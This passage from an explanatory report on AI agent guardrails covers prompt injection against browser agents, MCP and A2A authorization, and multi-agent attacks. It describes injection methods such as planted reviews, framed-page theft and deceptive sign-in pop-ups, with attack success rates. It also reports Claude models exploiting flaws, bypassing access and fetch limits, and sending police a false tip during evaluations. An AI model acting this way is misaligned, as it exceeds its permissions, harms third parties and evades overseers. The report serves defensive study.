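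5. Repeat the test after every change to the tools, the agent's model, the guardrail or the format of the data. Small changes can have large effects. Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies the source of a text, and when Liu used a generic tag instead of the one for tool results, its false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4% to 86%. Saved examples make most of the repeat cheap, but the developer also needs fresh traffic and new attacks, because both change over time. Uber keeps the old policy active until the new one has passed the saved tests, a period in shadow mode and a limited release.

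## Combining both kinds in agents that browse the web

A browser agent reads pages written by shops, advertisers and anonymous reviewers, so those pages could contain anything. But the browser's maker controls the ordinary software that fetches and displays them. Whatever a page contains, that software can refuse to open a site, hide part of a page from the agent or wait for the user's approval before a click. Fixed rules can't determine which sites a task needs or whether a button completes a purchase, so browser makers use models for those judgements and code to enforce the results.

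### What the same-origin policy protects

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, which usually means one website. A page from one origin can't read or change content from another unless the other site allows it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has an attacker's site open in one tab and a bank's site in another. The policy stops the attacker's site from reading the bank's page or its cookies, the small pieces of data that keep the user logged in. This holds even if the attacker's page displays the bank's page in a frame.

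An agent that works across sites can undo this protection because it reads and types on all of them, as the user would. Suppose the attacker's page contains the bank's page in a frame, a form that submits itself, and a planted instruction. The instruction tells any agent that summarises the page to include the framed content and type the summary into the form. If the user asks for a summary and the agent obeys the instruction, the attacker receives the bank details. This attack works only if the bank lets other sites frame its page and the user's login still works inside the frame. A malicious advertisement in a frame can also use an agent to steal from the page around it.

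Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### Chrome's design on a shopping task

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published in December 2025, describes Google's plan for this problem. The plan is a set of guardrails, which a shopping task can illustrate. A user asks the agent to find a well-reviewed T-shirt and order it, so the agent has to read a review site and then use a shop. The user is also logged in to webmail, and one of the reviews contains a planted instruction to open the latest email and post its contents as a comment.

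Chrome's agent has a planning model, a version of Gemini, that reads pages and chooses actions. When it proposes sites, a separate gating function decides which ones the task needs. In this example, the gating function would put the review site in a read-only set and the shop in a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type. Chrome then enforces the sets, so the agent can't open the webmail, which is in neither. The planning model also never receives frames from unrelated sites, such as advertisements beside the reviews. If the agent later tries to open a new site, or a page sends the browser to one, a model first checks whether that site is relevant.

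A URL can leak data by itself. If a planted instruction makes the model add the user's home address to the end of a URL, the site's owner receives that address as soon as the browser requests the page. Chrome therefore has a fixed check that restricts URLs written by the model to known, public ones.

While the planning model works, a classifier checks every page for planted instructions, and Chrome blocks actions based on content the classifier flags. Each proposed action also needs approval from a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. The critic receives a description of the action, such as adding a shirt to the cart, but no unfiltered page content, so instructions planted in a product review can't reach it directly. If it judges that the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it vetoes the action and returns feedback. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can hand control to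 the user. Google based this design partly on CaMeL, but it hides untrusted text from the critic instead of the planning model.

Some steps also need the user's agreement. Chrome asks before the agent opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password store. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step. The pause isn't guaranteed, because software first has to recognise that a click will complete a purchase.

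| Part of the design | What code does | What a model does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site sets | Blocks reading or acting outside the sets | Decides which sites the task needs | Mixed |
| Address check | Allows only known, public addresses | Nothing | Deterministic |
| Page detector | Stops actions based on flagged content | Judges whether a page is trying to divert the agent | Learned |
| User Alignment Critic | Withholds a vetoed action | Judges whether each action serves the user's goal | Learned |
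| Sensitive-site list | Asks the user before opening a listed site | Nothing | Deterministic |
| Password sign-in | Asks the user and keeps the password store from the model | Apparently nothing | Deterministic |
| Purchase confirmation | Waits for the user | Helps recognise consequential steps | Mixed |

The site sets count as mixed because a model judges each site once and code then applies that judgement to every later action. The critic and the detector make a new judgement each time.

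### A model decides where the barrier goes

Chrome enforces the site limits exactly. As long as the webmail stays outside both sets, no wording in a review can get the agent into it. But a model decides which sites go in the sets, and if it mistakes an attacker's imitation shop for a real one, Chrome will let the agent type the user's home address into it. The browser rules of Meng and colleagues have the same weakness, because a model chooses among them.

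Even so, judging sites has advantages over judging every action. Ordering the T-shirt might take 60 clicks but only three sites, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. It also makes these decisions without reading the pages. A person can check a list of three sites much more easily than 60 clicks, and Parker expects people to be able to audit the limits. But one wrong approval can expose the user for the rest of the session.

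Attackers can still influence the list. The planning model proposes new sites after reading untrusted pages, so a planted review can lead it to propose a site that looks like a place to buy a T-shirt. Site limits also don't protect against malicious text on an approved site. A fake review on the shop's own pages might persuade the agent to choose an overpriced shirt. Every action would then match the user's request, so the critic would probably approve each one. The user could still notice the price when Chrome asks for confirmation.

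When an operator knows the sites in advance, it can replace the model's choice with a fixed list. A purchasing department with five suppliers could allow only those suppliers' sites. The site barrier would be fully deterministic, although the agent could still order the wrong thing. A browser for the public can't work this way because nobody knows what the next user will ask for.

Parker gives no error rates for the gating function or the critic, so it is hard to judge from outside how often Chrome's models choose wrongly. Google runs automated attacks against the agent, prioritizing those that arrive through social media posts or advertisements and those that could cause lasting harm. It also pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the security boundaries.

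### What shipped, and what the Washington study found

The first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not which sites it could read. Parker explains that Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

By August 2026, Google was describing the critic and the site limits as protections for auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Chrome confines the agent to sites strictly relevant to the task. It doesn't mention separate sets of sites for reading and acting, so it is unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model. Chrome requires approval before high-stakes actions such as submitting a payment, finalising a contract or sending a mass email. Pages the agent opens in the background appear in the browser's history with a label.

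Companies that pay for Chrome's premium business version can add fixed limits of their own. An agent acting for an employee has the same access rights as the employee, so it can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. This prevents some leaks without anything having to judge the task, but it doesn't protect data that the employee is allowed to access.

The Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They carried out the full attack, stealing content from another site, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They didn't complete it on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet, but found that all three met the conditions for it if a prompt injection succeeded. Chrome's lack of a read-only set may partly explain why it met them, since the attack starts with the agent reading a frame from another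 site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found conditions under which an attacker might use the agent to act on another site in the user's name, or plant false information in the agent's long-term memory. Some agents could read passwords that the page displayed as dots, so a browser that keeps its password store away from the model also has to hide passwords from the model after filling them in.

The agents in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox were safer but could do less. The most restrictive products give the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let it operate the browser much as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for Chrome because it is a browser extension that can insert its own code into pages. These products may have changed since the tests, but developers still have to choose between usefulness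 and separation.

### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

Browser agents also process a page's appearance, which allows visual prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in something the page displays, such as a pop-up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences in November 2026 against pop-ups that look entirely ordinary. One displays a message that the session has expired, with a "Sign in" button. The button leads to the attacker, but its destination is visible only in the page's code. Clicking it downloads a file or opens either a fake sign-in form or a page that asks for permission.

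The test had 180 attack pages, based on ten websites, for each of two kinds of agent. One kind receives only screenshots and clicks at coordinates, while the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake form or granted the permission before the defence intervened.

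The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker that knew how each defence worked. Qwen3-VL-8B also served as this attacker and had up to ten tries per page to change the pop-up's wording and the background. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against some of the defences.

| Defence | List and screenshot, fixed attack | Same, adapted attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Same, adapted attack |
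|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89 | – | 92 | – |
| WARD (larger version), a page detector | 87 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 16 | 81 | 24 | 78 |
| DeAction, a model that checks each action | 70 | 74 | 61 | 88 |
| In-Context Defense, worked examples in the prompt | 91 | 95 | 37 | 70 |
| WASP prompt, an instruction to resist injections | 94 | 97 | 97 | 99 |

Adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across all the defences tested, 11 for one kind of agent and 10 for the other. Three further detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages.

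WARD's result is the most surprising because the detector did so well in its developers' tests. Zhang's team partly confirmed those tests, finding that WARD stopped every attack that used pop-ups from the older VPI benchmark, which state the harmful task openly. WARD had apparently learned to recognise suspicious instructions, and a request to sign in isn't suspicious by itself.

SnapGuard stopped most of the fixed attacks, but largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which was triggered by the plain borders in some of the screenshots. Once the attacker could change the background, most attacks got through. DeAction did better against pop-ups unrelated to the task, such as a request to install a browser extension.

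Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work by counting false alarms in 60 runs of each agent on harmless pages, half of them with a cookie notice. None of the detectors raised an alarm, but DeAction raised one in 43 of the 60 runs (72%) with the agent that received a list, and in 5 of 60 with the other agent. A guard that interrupts 72% of harmless runs is hard to use, even if it stops some attacks.

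The researchers also trained WARD on their attack pages, which reduced successful attacks to zero for both kinds of agent, apparently on the fixed versions of the pages. But retraining also raised its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups from 1% to 77% for one agent and to 39% for the other. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Since the harmful and harmless pop-ups can look alike, a detector needs information about where the button leads.

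A browser has that information. Chrome's design limits which sites the agent can open, which none of the defences in the benchmark did. Such a limit could stop the agent from reaching the fake sign-in page even if the pop-up looked completely normal. If the pop-up came from an advertiser's frame, Chrome's full design would hide it from the model. A model would still have to judge unfamiliar destinations, and many honest websites send users to a different domain to sign in. The limit would also have to cover file downloads. Testing this combination against the same attacks would be useful.

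The attacks succeeded so often partly because the agent was weak. Stronger models resist more of these attacks, and no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests. But a detector that misses an attack has failed even if the agent doesn't click. Pages that were adapted to a defence and had worked against Qwen also succeeded over 80% of the time against two other open models with the same defence.

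### Anthropic disconnects its evaluations

Agents can also cause trouble on websites that contain no attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

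In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and no one noticed for two months, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*.

The guardrails in Chrome's design would have caught some of this behaviour but not all of it. A detector of planted instructions can't catch misbehaviour that no planted instruction caused. A critic might approve a way around a fee, because reaching the data serves the user's goal. Pausing for the user's approval before submitting a form would help, but an unattended evaluation has no user to ask. The link-shortening case also shows a weakness in fixed rules about addresses. If a rule checks only the address the model requests, an approved shortening service can redirect the agent to a site the rule would have blocked, so the check has to run again on the final destination.

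Anthropic had already added a learned guardrail to its evaluations by August 2026, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the October cases involved agents whose tasks required them to search the web. These agents were expected to have internet access, so a classifier looking for escapes could easily miss what they did online. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for search and computer use.

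*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. It intends to keep them offline until it is confident it can control its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). A model without a connection can't submit a form to a real website, so nobody has to list the forbidden forms or train a classifier to recognise them.

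Anthropic can do this because evaluations can use saved or simulated pages. Those pages won't reproduce everything a model would encounter on the live web, so Anthropic loses some chances to observe the behaviour it is worried about. A shopping agent has to reach a real shop, so its developer can limit which sites it visits but can't block them all.

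## Agents that work across several organisations' systems

Many companies now give agents a direct connection to their systems, in addition to building websites for people. Suppose a bicycle maker's agent has to restock brakes. It reads a supplier's price list through a tool that runs on the supplier's server. It asks a freight broker's agent to find a delivery slot, then books the delivery through a carrier's service. Four companies take part, and each controls only its own systems.

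| Step | What the bicycle maker can check | What the other company can check | What these checks leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | Whether staff approved this tool | Whether the access token permits reading | Whether someone planted instructions in the list |
| Ask the broker's agent | Which details the message contains | Which company is calling, and what it may ask for | Who else will receive the details |
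| Book the delivery | The payee, and the price against a limit | The customer's account and credit | Whether the bicycle maker's staff want this booking |

### How agents connect to other companies

The supplier's tool probably uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent's software gets access to a restricted server:

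1. The software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to the service that issues tokens.
2. A user logs in to that service and approves the access.
3. The service issues a token with a limited scope, such as permission to read files.
4. The software sends the token with every request. The server checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and was meant for this server.

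The supplier's server must not pass the token on, and the carrier's server must reject it, so a dishonest supplier can't use it to book deliveries. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server returns an error listing the missing permission, and the software can request a token that includes it. The user may have to approve the wider access, and could do so out of habit.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses an attack on programs that log in to many servers, in which an attacker's server collects a login code meant for another server. If a login response names its issuer, the program must now check that name against the issuer it expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that ordinary web logins have long used such checks and that the revision mainly clarifies how they apply to agents.

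The broker's agent may use A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for agents that come from different companies and may not disclose how they work. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its abilities, address and login method, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under a 2025 version of A2A, companies obtain the credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes. The broker's agent should therefore show the bicycle maker only the tasks that the bicycle maker has a right to see.

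### An open ecosystem made of closed ones

Each of the four companies can treat its own systems as a closed environment, even though the whole chain is open. The supplier can issue a read-only token. The carrier can limit how much each customer books on credit. The bicycle maker can put a policy engine in front of its agent's outgoing calls. The July 2026 version of MCP makes checking those calls a little easier by putting the tool's name in the request's header, where a gateway can check it without reading the message body. Enforcing a price limit still requires reading the call's arguments.

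The carrier can also pause a booking and ask the bicycle maker's staff to confirm it. An MCP server may now ask such a question only while handling a request from the agent, according to the Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026). Because the carrier writes the question, staff should check the price against their own records.

This argument works well for single actions. If someone plants an instruction in the price list to delete the supplier's records, a read-only token blocks the deletion even if the agent attempts it. None of these limits requires one company to trust another's agent.

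But the owner has to set the limit, and authorization in MCP is optional. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou and colleagues probed candidate addresses from two security search engines. They found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which exposed tools without authentication, as Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers in July 2026 and found weak or missing authentication on 380. Some open servers may offer only public information, which needs no login, but a company can't assume that the servers its agent uses have any access control.

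Separate limits also don't enforce one limit across the whole chain. If the bicycle maker allows its agent $5,000 at each of three carriers, a hijacked agent can spend $15,000 without exceeding any single limit. The bicycle maker can solve this by paying every carrier from one account with a single cap, because all the money then passes through a point it controls.

Data is harder to control, because it can be copied and sent on. Suppose the bicycle maker doesn't want a rival to learn how many brakes it is ordering for a new model. Its software can block all messages to the rival and leave the quantity out of its message to the broker. But the broker needs the shipment's weight, which reveals the quantity. If the broker asks five carriers for quotes and the rival owns one of them, the rival gets the information without any company breaking its own rules. The bicycle maker could check only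 the broker, which knows the carriers but may not know who the bicycle maker's rivals are.

No single enforcement point covers the rule "this data must not reach a competitor". The closest rule the bicycle maker can enforce alone is to send the broker less detail, such as a weight range instead of an exact weight. For the rest, it needs a contract with the broker, which lets it seek damages after a leak but doesn't prevent one.

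### Remote tools and the content they carry

The supplier can change its remote tool at any time, so the bicycle maker's approval covers only the tool as it was when approved. MCP is designed on the assumption that tools will change, so a server's list of tools comes with an expiry time, after which the agent's software should fetch the list again. The bicycle maker could compare each new list with the approved one and block any tool whose description has changed. This check wouldn't detect a change in what the server does if the description stayed the same.

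Servers also appear and disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 live servers in one scan and couldn't find 193 of them in the next, within three days. Some may have been temporarily unreachable, but a list of approved servers needs regular checks. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises companies to try any others on fake data first, though a dishonest owner could still behave well during the trial.

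An honest supplier can also pass on an attack if someone inserts an instruction into a product description. Anthropic recommends scanning what a tool returns before the agent reads it, even though scanning adds delay and misses some attacks. If the agent follows the inserted instruction, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, which leaves investigators little evidence.

### Checks when one agent hands work to another

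Suppose the bicycle maker uses two agents of its own, one to read the price list and one to place orders. The first agent's report may contain a sentence that a stranger wrote. If the second agent trusts the report because it comes from inside the company, it will trust that sentence more than it would have on the supplier's page. Anthropic warns that this kind of trust gives prompt injection a new route. Using two agents can also help prevent injection if the first returns only structured facts, such as a part number and a price.

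According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge actions and checks both ends of a handover between agents. The model first checks whether the main agent should be allowed to delegate the work. This has to happen before the second agent starts, because the main agent's instruction then replaces the user's message, and work the user never requested would look fully authorised.

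The judge also reviews the second agent's actions as they happen. When that agent finishes, the judge reviews its full action history, because planted text may have diverted the agent partway through. If the judge finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the result but still passes it to the main agent. This preserves useful work but relies on the main agent's model to act on the warning. The error rates that Anthropic published at launch are for single actions, so they don't measure how often either handover check fails.

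Anthropic can run both checks because its software controls both agents. The bicycle maker can check what it sends to the broker's agent, but it can't review that agent's history unless the broker shares it. A2A lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal workings, which protects the broker's business secrets but hides the history that a return check needs.

### CaMeL for several agents

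CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions, but its guarantee fails when agents hand each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrated this in October 2026 with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent had a second agent fetch the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

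The planted text changed neither agent's plan because neither planning model saw it. The first agent then included the summary in a message to a third, the notification agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added the email. The paper calls this boundary laundering. It also proves that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any tree of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

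The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, such as "send the attached summary to Julie". The summary itself is passed separately as a variable, which that model can't read. An interpreter blocks the handover if any part of the instruction depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the variable's labels, so the receiving agent can apply policies based on where the data came from.

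The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and setting, and 97 tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that worked: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
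| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attacks. Those that still worked all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them too. However, the AgentDojo attacks weren't designed to pass between agents, so separate protection might do much worse against attacks that were.

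*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of completed tasks as modest for the strongest models, which is fair for the step from separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL but less so for the total loss. GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks, although the attacks it was protected from had never worked on it. Stronger attacks might have. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, GPT-5.5 fell from 88% to 80% and Fable 5 from 88% to 68%.

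Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before receiving any data. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the first agent's plan used it without detecting the mismatch. A buyer's agent could make the same mistake with a similar part number.

Multi-CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to any agent's plan, but the text can still influence which of the planned branches runs. The researchers didn't test any data policies, so their results don't show how well multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker from changing an address or an account number.

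The guarantee assumes that the agents form a tree, in which each takes instructions from only one other, that they all run the special interpreter, and that the interpreter tracks every dependency correctly. The current interpreter still misses some of the indirect flows that Garby's team found in CaMeL. One company can work towards these conditions, but the bicycle maker can't verify from outside that the broker's agent keeps its data away from its planning model. The broker's agent also takes instructions from the broker, so the agents don't form a tree.

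### What identity, signatures and labels would add

A shared identity scheme would let the carrier know which company's agent is booking and on whose behalf. It would also let the bicycle maker cancel one agent's access without locking out the employee who uses it. Claude Cowork already works this way within Anthropic's systems, where each session has its own limited token. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity across platforms or inherit its user's permissions.

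An extension to the Model Context Protocol already lets companies manage part of this centrally, by having a company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, grant employees access to MCP servers. But the supplier and the carrier have to accept that provider, and somebody has to decide what each agent may do at each of them. A server that calls another service also needs a separate token for it, so the last service in a chain may not be able to identify who made the original request unless the companies make further arrangements.

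Signatures would help settle disputes. A2A supports signed Agent Cards, and a signed booking would let the carrier prove which agent sent it. But a hijacked agent's requests would still carry valid signatures. MCP specifies trace identifiers that can follow a call through a server to the services behind it. If every company recorded these identifiers and shared its records, investigators could reconstruct the path of a leak afterwards.

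Labels that travel with data come closest to enforcing the rule about competitors. An A2A task has a field for custom data, so the bicycle maker could attach a label that lists the permitted recipients. The broker's software would have to interpret the label, copy it onto everything derived from the shipment details, and refuse to send labelled data to anyone not on the list. MCP's authorization rules cover who may call a server, not what the server's owner later does with the data. The broker has a commercial reason to ask as many carriers as possible, and the bicycle maker can't inspect the broker's systems to see whether it obeys the label.

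### Preventing and punishing in a simulated society

Companies that can't inspect each other could agree on rules and either block violations or punish them afterwards. In November 2026, *Guardrails Between Agents* compared these approaches in a simulated town of ten agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). The paper reports four studies with 79 runs, each lasting two or three simulated days.

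With prevention, code blocked every call to a crime tool. With deterrence, the crime went ahead, but victims and witnesses could report it, and the town penalised the offender if the report was proven. Reports were proven either by witnesses, with odds based on Australian police figures, or by a signed record of every action. In the second study, agents could report a crime only at the police station. In the third, they could report from anywhere, but only deterrence was tested. The third study's runs were also a day shorter, so the two studies' crime totals aren't comparable.

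| Study | Rule | Crimes in five runs | Reports proven |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Second | No enforcement | 191 | 0 of 3 |
| Second | Deterrence, witnesses | 267 | 17 of 43 |
| Second | Deterrence, signed record | 260 | 11 of 11 |
| Second | Prevention | 0 | – |
| Third | Deterrence, witnesses | 154 | 21 of 50 |
| Third | Deterrence, signed record | 118 | 36 of 39 |

Prevention was guaranteed to result in zero crimes because the code that defined the crimes also blocked them. The results for deterrence are more informative. In the third study, a penalised agent typically committed its next crime within one simulated hour. In the first study, agents that had to sign every action but faced no enforcement committed an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without signatures, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

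However, the test made it hard for penalties to deter crime. One agent, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study. The expected penalty for intimidation was also lower than the gain. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points. Higher penalties might have worked better, at least on the other nine agents. Real penalties also fall on an agent's owner, who can lose money or a contract and can switch the agent off.

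The fourth study is closer to the bicycle maker's situation. Its agents were divided among three organisations, one of which also ran the platform, checked every action and judged the reports. When the host was honest, no crimes occurred. In other runs, a script made the host cheat by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from the log and filing false reports about others. Its agents then committed 71 crimes in five runs. The host upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints from agents.

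In the alternative design, each organisation checked every signed action itself, and an action took effect only if all the other organisations accepted it. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers expected these outcomes from the design, so the runs mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. The agents' passivity was less predictable. They kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none proposed removing one of the cheating organisation's agents, although they had the tools to do so.

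The study supports the limited conclusion that companies can each enforce a rule without trusting a central platform, if they can state the rule in terms that code can decide. The simulation is weak evidence of how often real agents or platforms would misbehave. It used one model, and its agents couldn't attack the protocol. The three researchers designed parts of the technology they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They didn't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block.

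The shared record would not solve the bicycle maker's problem with its rival either. Every party keeps a copy of every entry, so if the rival's carrier took part, the rival would get any shipment details in the record.

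## Choosing guardrails for a particular deployment

It makes sense to choose measures that remove a risk altogether before those that only reduce it, because each choice affects how much the later measures have to catch. An agent that can't send email needs no rule about recipients, and a reliable limit on payments leaves fewer payments for a model to judge.

### The order of decisions

1. List the harms that nobody can undo. Díaz and colleagues want a person to confirm large deletions, significant financial transactions and changes to security settings, and add that the damage from a data leak is often irreversible. The list should name outcomes, such as "a stranger receives a customer's address". If it names only attacks, such as "prompt injection", it leaves out honest mistakes that do the same damage.

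2. Remove powers the task doesn't need. Nobody can misuse a tool the agent doesn't have. Leftover credentials suggest that somebody skipped this step. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers gaps in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next, which doesn't involve email.

3. Enforce what the developer can state as a rule, wherever the environment meets the four conditions for a hard boundary. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes policies that exist only in the prompt as "Pretty Please" enforcement, and advises against relying on them where code could do the job. The rules themselves need testing. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based system for checking agents' tools, recommends scenarios written by outsiders and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately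 breaks a rule. If every test still passes, the tests weren't checking that rule.

4. Confine the process. Limits on files and network connections also apply to commands that nobody foresaw. Anthropic adds that tight limits let a company relax its supervision, and offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. The limits are too loose if the agent can read an important password inside them, and probably too tight if users keep running commands outside them.

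5. Assign a learned guardrail to what remains. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a separately trained guard cut the rate of forbidden calls from the 13% to 15% seen with a prompt alone to about 8%. The improvement is useful but far from a guarantee. An operator has done this step badly if it can't say how often the guardrail misses on its own traffic, or if nothing else stands between the agent and a harm from the first step.

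6. Send a few high-stakes cases to a person. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so every needless question makes the important ones less effective. An approval rate near 100% may mean that the requests are harmless or that nobody reads them. The operator can find out by occasionally inserting a fake request that anyone should refuse.

7. Narrow the task if the remaining risk is too high. An agent can draft a payment for a person to send, or work on a copy of the data. Anthropic made a similar decision about a whole model in April 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release at that point. A team that keeps adding detectors for the same harm, while attacks keep succeeding, should consider narrowing the task instead.

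For an agent whose main tool is a command line, the fourth step usually achieves more than the third, because most rules about the text of commands are easy to bypass.

### What the main positions disagree about

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Carnegie Mellon group would accept much of this order, but they differ on how far to rely on a model's assessment.

Microsoft originally took the strictest position. Its *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision from March, keeps language models out of the toolkit's decisions to allow or deny an action. Microsoft wants these decisions to be testable, auditable and safe when something fails, so they can't depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". It also wants them fast enough to run before every action. It accepts that any judgement about open-ended text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the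 policies.

Rules that check each action separately can miss harmful combinations, as Microsoft acknowledges in its toolkit's list of limitations. If a policy lets an agent read the customer database and post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list there. Microsoft therefore recommends using a separate model-based filter alongside the toolkit.

Microsoft has since given models a larger role. Its *Glossary* lists the Agent Control Specification as the policy layer in version 5.0 of the toolkit. In this specification, classifiers and language models can supply evidence, and a fixed policy turns it into a verdict. People can still read and test the policy, but any mistakes in the models' evidence carry over into its verdicts.

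Hong and colleagues use rules wherever feasible and models for the important requirements that rules can't cover. They have commercial software in mind, where one leaked patient database can do severe damage. In such settings, they argue, being able to rule out certain actions matters more than how an agent usually behaves.

Google holds that neither kind of guardrail is enough alone. Díaz and colleagues argue that fixed rules lack context and can restrict an agent too much, while attackers can still fool models. Anthropic first limits the agent's environment, then tries to steer the model's behaviour. Where it can't limit the environment, it says it has to rely on the model layer.

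Part of the disagreement is about how much of the risk a developer can write as rules. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the requirements for three narrow agents, but that result is weak evidence about a coding agent that accepts any request. The other part is about whether a known miss rate is acceptable. Anthropic accepts a known miss rate for auto mode, partly because many users were approving nearly everything anyway and a sandbox can limit the damage. A hospital can't limit the damage from a leaked database in the same way. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them are often describing different agents.

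They still differ on whether a model should be able to block an action that the rules allow. If an action runs only when both the rules and the model allow it, the model can't weaken the rules' guarantee. Microsoft's objections about reliability still apply, since the same action might pass one day and fail the next, and during an outage the operator must either stop the agent or run it without the check. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when the model guards against a serious harm that the rules don't cover. Letting a model override a rule's block is much harder to justify, because it gives up the guarantee.

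### What a model adds to a set of rules

In *AgentTrust*, Chenglin Yang (2026) measured the effect of adding a model to rules for shell commands, web requests and similar actions. AgentTrust has 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or hold for review. In the first experiment, software sent every action the rules hadn't blocked to DeepSeek-V3, an older language model, and applied the stricter of the two verdicts. Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) tested newer models and a more selective design.

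| Test set | Setup | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 300 actions, first paper | Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% |
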